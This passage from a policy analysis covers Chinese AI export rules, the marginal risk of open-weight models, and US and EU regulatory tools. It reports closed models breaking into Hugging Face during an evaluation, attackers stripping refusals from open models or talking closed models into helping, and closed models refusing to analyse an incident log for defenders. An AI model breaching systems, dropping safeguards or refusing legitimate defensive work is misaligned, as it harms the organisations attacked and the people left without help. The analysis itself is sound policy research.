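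On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and overseas licensing. Headlines such as The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval, which probably overstates it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguish registration, which gives the government information, from a licence. Foreigners could also already use DeepSeek's models.

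The post named no model versions, destinations or documents. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

According to ChinaTalk's figures, neither company had released a model that met either numerical test. They may have registered because of the top-ten test, another item on the list or a larger planned model, or out of caution. The registrations suggest that the system affects more developers than the numerical tests alone would.

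World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% on 23 October and those of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, by more than 8%. Investors seemed relieved, possibly because they had feared a ban and instead saw a registration process that took less than a week.

### What is Beijing trying to protect?

The ministry gives safety as its main reason. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson also said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. The fear of misuse explains the proposed ban on malicious-code technology well, but it doesn't explain why publishing a frontier model's weights should be easier than installing them for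 one identifiable customer. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would have more reason to worry about publication than about installation.

ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models have more to do with protecting intellectual property, though Xi has described such protection as a matter of national security. On this reading, Chinese companies can publish weights to win users but should not let foreigners acquire the methods and teams that produced them. That fits the Manus case and the inclusion of training code and checkpoints in the controls. It also helps explain the generous treatment of open releases, because Moonshot can publish K3 without revealing everything it would need to build K4. However, weights are also valuable intellectual property, and the ministry would let companies give them away.

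Other commentators see the draft as an attempt to gain bargaining power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that Chinese regulators are looking for new leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earth metals. Taiwan-based UDN's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. The ministry denies that the draft targets any country, but Beijing has used the catalogue in a trade dispute before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

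Weights give China much less leverage than rare earths do. Factories need new deliveries of metal, so China can pressure them by stopping shipments, but weights keep working once downloaded. Beijing's leverage comes from models it has not yet allowed to be released. That leverage is greatest over countries with no other supplier of comparable models, which excludes the United States because it has its own closed developers.

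Protecting intellectual property best explains the controls on large models, and safety best explains the bans on attack tools. Bargaining power may be a welcome by-product. A licensing system lets officials pursue different aims in different cases.

### Will China release everything anyway?

No final catalogue seems to have appeared since comments closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still treated the bans and licences as proposals, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December.

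Opponents of restrictions on American models often say that China will release everything anyway. For the next few models, the evidence mostly supports this claim. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, it proposes automatic licences for open releases, and there is no public evidence that it has blocked one. The draft rule may speed up publication, because developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rule takes effect.

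The claim is much weaker as a prediction about every future model. Beijing has proposed treating the release of powerful weights as an export and has started collecting information about such exports. It has also proposed outright bans for some technologies. If it wanted to stop a particular release, it would soon have a legal procedure for doing so. Companies might also hold models back without an order from Beijing, as Alibaba did with its best model and Z.ai did for a time with GLM-5.3.

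The hardest case will probably be a Chinese model as good at breaking into computers as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to two of Reuters' sources, Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington could use Mythos against Chinese interests. If a Chinese developer published a model with the same skills, anyone could use it, including against Chinese networks. It is unclear whether the proposed ban on malicious-code technology would cover a general-purpose model with those skills. If it did, the developer could not publish the weights; otherwise, the developer might need only an automatic licence.

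## How much risk an open release adds

If a Chinese developer did publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the harm would depend on what attackers could already do without it. Researchers call the risk a release adds beyond that its marginal risk. A model that explains how influenza spreads adds almost none, because an encyclopedia explains it too. The marginal risk might be large if a model lets an untrained person break into a hospital's network and no other free model already can.

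Supporters and opponents of open release both use the idea of added risk, but they often reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they compare it with different things.

### How to assess marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step method adapted from computer security. An analyst first names one kind of misuse and the people likely to attempt it, then establishes how common that misuse already is and which defences already limit it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the problem worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

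They applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. Abusers had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models still made the problem considerably worse. People could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with others who had no technical skill, and many of the models ran on a laptop or a phone. The developer of a closed model could block such requests, but users of an open model could easily get around any block.

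By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools had existed for many years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

They checked seven published studies of different misuses against the six steps and found gaps in six of the studies. None of those six could show by itself that open models had added risk, though the gaps don't make the studies wrong.

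The low rating for finding flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe now that anyone can download a model that has completed a simulated network attack. The method has lasted better, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks and can't reveal harms that nobody has thought of.

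### Compared with what?

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that can write working attacks on known software flaws. The model adds a great deal to what an attacker could do with a web search, but it may add only a little to what the best available open model already allows. If a closed model can already write better attacks, the new one may add no new capability.

The comparison with closed models is the hardest to make because it depends on how much help attackers can get from a closed model despite its safeguards. If they can easily trick it into complying, they already have most of what an open model would give them. If the safeguards hold, even a weaker open model could add more risk than the closed one did. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass but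 that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The added risk also depends on the attacker. A state with its own hackers might gain almost nothing from Kimi K3, while a small criminal group might gain a lot. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they test a model. Otherwise two teams can disagree about a model's risk only because they assumed different attackers.

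### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left it as capable as before. They then trained other versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

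The table compares these altered versions with other models and with people. OpenAI's "High" level in biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests | Equal or worse on every test |
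| Human experts | Better on one set of written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured comparison, but it failed tasks that OpenAI expects a professional to solve |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Below | Below |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

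That seems a fair conclusion for August 2025, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so the table probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. But for biology, they used a version of o3 that never refused as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model. If o3's real safeguards worked well, attackers were getting less help than that, and gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests. OpenAI also didn't compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking.

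The hacking results suggest that later open models can become better at hacking even if nobody trains them for it. Extra training barely helped the model, and it failed every simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. But most of its mistakes had little to do with security. It managed time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Developers work on these weaknesses for commercial reasons, since customers want programming assistants that don't give up too soon.

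### When small increases add up

Suppose ten developers each publish a model, one after another, and each model adds 2% to the level of risk that existed just before it. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can measure the risk so precisely. Every developer could truthfully report a small increase over the previous model. But after all ten releases the risk would be

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

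times its original level, an increase of about 22%. After 35 such releases it would have doubled.

A series of open releases can reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little to the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to a boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" and rejects comparisons with earlier open models as the basis for a release decision. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on such comparisons, but they also want developers to consider the absolute level of risk to prevent this gradual increase.

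Something like this has already happened with hacking, although not every step was small. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, including in cyber skills. Eight months later Moonshot announced K3, which completed a simulated network attack. An official who had compared each model only with the one before it could have missed part of the rise in hacking ability.

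Still, the tenth developer in the example is right that holding back its model would avoid only the last 2%, because the other nine are already public. Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how much its own decision changes the risk. A government that can set a rule for all ten developers has to consider the whole 22%. Much of the argument between open developers and their critics comes from this difference.

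Risk also doesn't have to accumulate. If defenders reduced it by 2% between releases, it would stay almost exactly at its starting level. Whether they can do this depends on the field and on whether anyone funds the work.

### Can a safeguard survive publication?

Each release would add less risk if the model stayed safe after publication, but refusal training doesn't ensure this. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make such tampering harder.

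Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may work better than adding defences after training, because an attacker then has to train the model on the missing subject, which is harder than getting it to output what it has already learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective than such defences at preventing harmful fine-tuning.

OpenAI had less success when it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had been trained on the full datasets. After removing the refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general abilities would predict.

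The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues find that the effects of filtering last best when it covers a whole area of science, and that it works poorly on narrow topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They also note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one attempt worked and another failed.

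Filtering out a whole area makes a model less useful for legitimate work. In one of the more successful experiments, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a model that knows little virology is less helpful to someone designing a vaccine. Filtering may suit hacking even less, because programmers need to understand how attacks work before they can prevent them. A model with web access might also look up some of what the filter removed. Learning to browse was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology during OpenAI's tests.

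Modular training, in which the developer withholds the dangerous parts of a model, might avoid some of this loss. But nobody knows how cleanly developers could separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a frontier model, or how easily an attacker could train that knowledge back in.

A lasting safeguard only has to make restoring a skill harder than getting the same help elsewhere. For the same reason, one developer's careful filtering does little good if a rival publishes an equally capable model without it.

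### What novices can do in a laboratory

A model can answer biology questions very well and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, one group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the internet group's small advantage could easily be due to chance. The trial makes it very unlikely that the models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

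The age of the models also limits the result. The trial is relevant to open models such as Kimi K2.6, which roughly matches the best closed models of mid-2025, but much less relevant to K3 or GLM-5.3. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, and the joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber skills.

The result fits a point Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024. They cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did, and added that information might not be the main obstacle and that governments might do more good by intervening at later stages. A novice who knows every step still has to get the materials and make the procedure work. But people with some laboratory training, whom the trial did not test, might gain more from a good model than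 complete beginners do.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Hacking is easier to test because the model can do the whole job itself. In the joint assessment, K3 got further than GLM-5.2 through a simulated network attack, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar improvement. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in one of the company's test suites, often stopping after exploring the target or beginning an attack. K3 kept track of its work and recovered from setbacks well enough to solve some of the challenges. It made progress on Irregular's hardest set but had no confirmed successes.

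K3 clearly extended what open models could do. It added no new skill compared with the best closed models, which stayed well ahead of it in the joint assessment. But a closed provider can block an attacker, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests, according to TechInformed.

The extra risk from K3 probably falls mainly on small organisations with weak defences. A large bank already has to defend against attackers who are better than K3. A dental practice may have been safe mostly because no skilled attacker thought it worth the time, and a free model that can run all night could change that. The attacker would still need a way into the network and the hardware to run K3.

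GLM-5.3's later lead among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index comes mostly from tests of writing exploits, so it is a poor guide to how well the model would carry out an entire attack. These results all show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure actual harm. Finding out whether people carry out such attacks requires looking at recorded misuse.

### Misuse on record

The clearest documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The marginal risk is already observable, and it came from models far less powerful than the ones that now worry security agencies. A rule that required tests only for models near the frontier of general ability would probably have missed these image generators.

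There is less evidence about text models. Researchers have found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but finding them doesn't establish how often people used them or whether they worked better than other tools. Criminals also misuse closed models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing legitimate security work.

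The two records are hard to compare because the developer of a closed model can find abuse in its logs and report it, while the developer of an open model has no such logs. Users of an open model can also remove any hidden marks that identify a text or picture as the model's work, as Tse and colleagues point out. We should therefore expect to hear more about the misuse of closed models even if open ones did equal damage. The small number of documented attacks with open text models is only weak evidence that those models are safe.

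Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, out of their list of risks. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than closed release does. The best-known incident of 2026 fits their judgement, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed and did so during OpenAI's own evaluation.

### Attackers and defenders in cyber

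An attacker needs only one flaw, but the defender can read the organisation's code, watch its network and test everything in advance. Kapoor and colleagues thought this better access would favour defenders, because they could use AI to go through far more data than their staff could.

The models' reliability may matter as much as their capability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live network will be noticed, but a company testing its own software can keep trying, as can a criminal searching public code for flaws on his own computer. An unreliable model is therefore more useful to the company than to the intruder. K3 is more reliable, which reduces the company's advantage.

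Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. Bengio and colleagues mention that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. Google has engineers who can act on such a discovery at once. A small town may run old software that nobody maintains, and a better flaw-finding model won't help the town unless someone uses it on the town's behalf. In the near term, open models probably help well-staffed defenders and leave poorly staffed ones worse off.

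### What happened at Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of the first real examples of an autonomous AI attack. Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the attacker had got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

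The closed models that the staff tried first refused to analyze the log because it was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that the providers' filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to reconstruct the attack, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the stolen credentials nor the attacker's data left the company.

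At that point the company did not know which model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

People drew different lessons from the incident. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that rules restricting legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agreed that the filters were helping Chinese competitors but wanted American companies to give vetted users more access instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument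 against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and check it, before they need it.

That advice is sensible, and the case is good evidence that open weights can help in an emergency, but it has limits. The estimate of how much time GLM-5.2 saved comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The company also had the hardware and expert staff to run a large model at short notice, which most victims lack. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, so the company might not need an open model next time. Nobody knows whether the job required a model as good as GLM-5.2, which was then a month old. An older open model might have been enough, since reading a log is easier than breaking into a network.

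### Attackers and defenders in biology

Biology gives attackers a clearer advantage. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers already have the upper hand over defenders and that AI may increase their advantage. The main defences are physical and slow, as in Amodei's example of a pandemic virus. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, public health agencies can watch for outbreaks, and governments can stockpile vaccines and medicines. AI can help with some of this work, for example by speeding up the search for treatments. But there is little evidence of how well any of these measures would work against an attack planned with AI.

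Biology and cybersecurity also differ in who the defenders are. Every hospital, school and shop with a computer network has to defend it, and no company could vet them all for special access to a closed model. Relatively few organisations develop vaccines or run disease surveillance, and most of them are easy to identify, so the developer of a closed model could give them a version with fewer restrictions. Publishing the weights therefore adds much less to defence in biology than in cybersecurity, but gives attackers the same freedom in both.

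This argument is weaker outside rich countries. A public health laboratory in a poor country may be legitimate and well known locally but still have little chance of getting an American company's approval to use its model. An open model might be the only capable one it can use. The best solution would be for companies to make vetted access easier to get, but it is far from certain that they would.

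### Which findings would change minds?

The most useful new evidence in biology would be a much larger laboratory trial. It would have to use current open models with their refusals removed and include both novices and people with some training. If the people with AI did much better than those with only the internet, supporters of publication could no longer rely on the 153-person trial. If there were no difference between the groups in a trial of several hundred people, the case for withholding models on biological grounds would be much weaker, at least until better models arrived.

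Evidence about real victims of cyberattacks is missing. Supporters of open release should change their view if investigators trace a run of successful attacks on small organisations to one open model, and the attackers previously lacked the skill to carry them out. Opponents should change theirs if capable open models circulate for a couple of years and investigators look seriously for a rise in such attacks but find none.

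Hugging Face could also run a cheap experiment by putting the same log through open models from a year earlier and through a closed model with trusted access. If both kinds of model did as well as GLM-5.2, defenders would have less need of each new open release. Delangue's argument would be much stronger if both failed.

Evidence about safeguards could weaken the case against open release in two ways. Someone who opposes publishing frontier models because of biological weapons would have little left to object to if a well-funded team tried and failed to teach a model the dangerous knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data. Testers might instead find that they can routinely get dangerous help from closed models despite their safeguards. Advocates of closed release would then have to accept that attackers already have much of what an open model would give them.

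## What governments can restrict once weights are public

If new evidence convinced the US government that Kimi K3 was too dangerous to be public, no official could make it private again. The government could still give orders to organizations under its jurisdiction, such as companies that host the model, agencies that buy software and firms that sell chips to Chinese developers.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched |
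|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on publishing weights | Developers the government can punish | Their future releases | Existing copies and foreign releases |
| Export controls on weights | Whoever holds unpublished weights | Transfers of closed models abroad | Published weights |
| Use bans | People and companies in the country | Open commercial use | Users abroad and people who ignore the law |
| Sanctions on developers | Companies that deal with the developer | Sales, payments and partnerships | Copies people have already downloaded |
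| Procurement bans | Public agencies and their suppliers | Use in government systems | Most of the private market |
| Disclosure duties | Companies that use the model | Undisclosed use | The use itself |
| Testing duties | Developers about to release a model | Untested releases | Models already published |
| Controls on chips and rented computing | Chip sellers and data centres | Some future training | Models that already exist |

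Most of these measures work much better on law-abiding companies than on attackers. That may be good enough for a government that worries about dependence on China, but it's a serious weakness for one that worries about crime.

### Limits on publishing weights

A government has the most control over weights before a developer publishes them. No US federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing. In July 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. It recommended that officials collect evidence, including how far open models trailed closed ones, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became large enough. NTIA didn't set the thresholds itself, so it is hard to say whether K3 would have crossed one.

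American developers mattered more when NTIA gave this advice. Its examples of developers that had published weights were Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, most of which are American and none Chinese. An American limit on publication would have covered most of those developers, but it wouldn't cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

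In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further in favour of openness. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It also asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI began publishing the results that September.

An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America probably wouldn't slow China. This is convincing for models that trail the Chinese ones, since attackers could use the Chinese models anyway and Americans would lose a domestic alternative. It is less convincing for an American model that can do something dangerous that no public model can. Blocking that release would keep the ability out of circulation until a foreign developer matched it and released the weights. China has also drafted controls, but it proposes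 easy licences for open releases.

### The export rule that spared published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau worried that anyone who stole these weights could copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

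The US AI Diffusion Rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve exports to a short list of allies and refuse the rest. AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that the controls also covered weights trained abroad in facilities that used controlled American chips. But foreign customers could use the models through an app or a paid API.

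The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted all open-weight models from its export licence requirement. American export regulations don't cover "published" technology, so a developer could have avoided needing a licence by publishing the weights.

The rule also exempted closed models that took less computation to train than the most computation-heavy published model. The threshold was therefore

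T = max(10^26, C)

where C is the computation used to train that published model. Suppose a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could then have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without a licence, although it exceeded the original threshold. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes the same exemption. Neither account limits it to American models, so a large enough Chinese release could apparently have loosened American controls.

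This was sensible, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the rule measured models only by computation, and efficient developers can match an older closed model with much less computation, as DeepSeek did with R1. A closed model could therefore have needed a licence even after an open-weight model had overtaken it.

BIS exempted closed models built on published ones, as long as additional training stayed within a limit, but the two legal summaries give different limits. ArentFox Schiff puts it at the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, while Mondaq gives 10^25 FLOP or 10%.

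BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not, but it left the text in the regulations. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warned in July 2026 that officials could start enforcing it without writing a new rule. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. By then, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict closed models in other ways. In June 2026, it used unpublished letters to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models.

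### Use bans and sanctions

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest American restriction in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. His bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. Wilful violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Downloading DeepSeek's weights would probably have counted as an import. The export ban might also have applied to American developers who publish weights, since people in China can download them. Congress has not passed the bill.

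The administration has considered milder options. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarised an Axios report that officials had discussed security warnings, sanctions, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American hosts of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules on Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The release of K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened supporters of restrictions.

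Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would avoid a formal ban and create just enough legal risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". A bank might drop Qwen after a vague government warning, even if the warning didn't require it to. This approach would take the government little effort, but a company can't easily challenge a warning in court or find out what would satisfy the officials who issued it.

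The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report from the same month that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds. A selective ban does less damage than a blanket restriction, and officials can base it on tests of the model in question. But developers publish new versions every few months, so officials would have to decide about each one. By mid-November, according to The Straits Times, American officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies over their models.

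Sanctions on the developers also seemed close in July. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Zhou reports that by mid-October the administration had not listed any in response to the distillation accusations.

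Putting a developer on the Entity List wouldn't stop Americans from using its models, because the list restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025, and Zhipu still published GLM-5.2 the following year. A listing can make it harder for a developer to get chips and technical help, which may slow its next model. It can also create legal risk for American companies that work closely with the developer.

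The Treasury could go further by freezing a developer's assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. That would stop payments to Moonshot for access to K3, but it might not apply to free downloads, because the main emergency sanctions law doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers model weights.

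### Government purchases and public disclosure

The government has more power over software it buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. Agencies would have to remove such software from their systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

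A second proposal, section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill, applies only to the Defense Department but defines the banned models more precisely. It names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, and also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither proposal had become law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

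Anysphere's Composer 2 would almost certainly count as derived from a Kimi model. Thinking Machines' Inkling is harder to judge because only part of its training used Kimi K2.5. Much would depend on what officials meant by "substantially".

Procurement bans are fairly easy to enforce because a supplier has to sign a contract. The agency can use the contract to make the supplier state which models its product uses, and can punish it for lying. These bans can also affect the private market, because a company that sells the same product to the army and to shops may prefer to remove Kimi altogether rather than maintain two versions. They are a good response to the fear of backdoors, since a hidden fault could do some of its worst damage in government systems.

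The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November would apply to private companies. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that it uses Qwen. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Disclosure could help customers who don't want to rely on Chinese AI, and it would give the government better evidence of how common these models are. But customers can't learn much about what happens to their data from a model's name. If Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba receives none of that data. A useful notice would also include who runs the model and where. Some companies might not know what to disclose, because they buy software from a supplier that buys its model from someone else.

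### Testing duties in the United States

The American government has a framework for testing models before release, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are public. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. The White House showed the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, people familiar with the framework told American media that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that developers submit them voluntarily.

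The White House's voluntary testing framework exempts American open-weight models, though officials may include them later if their capabilities increase sharply. The White House has not published the framework's text. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, and called it a "de facto" licensing system. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

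Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration exempted open models because it wants more American ones. The exemption does little harm while American open models trail Chinese models that are already public. It would be much harder to defend if an American developer wanted to publish the weights of a model close to the frontier.

### Where the EU's exemption ends

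The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on developers of the most capable models, whether those models are open or closed. The Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including a Chinese company that publishes one for Europeans to download.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

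To qualify for the exemption, the licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers risky.

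Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice as much computation as the European threshold. Several leading open models may therefore have to meet the full European duties, although their developers don't always reveal how much they used.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would be serious for a small developer such as Z.ai, but it would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot and European hosts could obey by taking K3 down, but existing copies would remain.

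The European law gives developers a reason to test models before publishing them, and it works best on companies that want European customers. It doesn't settle how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it closed. Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for that decision.

### Chips and rented computing

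Controls on computing power are aimed at future models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which are physical goods that a government can count and inspect.

The United States has both loosened and tightened these controls in 2026. In January it began reviewing case by case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of refusing them by default, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). In November it moved against Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

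Renting had been an obvious way around the chip controls. A company based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to US AI chips abroad on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about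 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

We can estimate how much training that allows with

t = C / (n × p × u)

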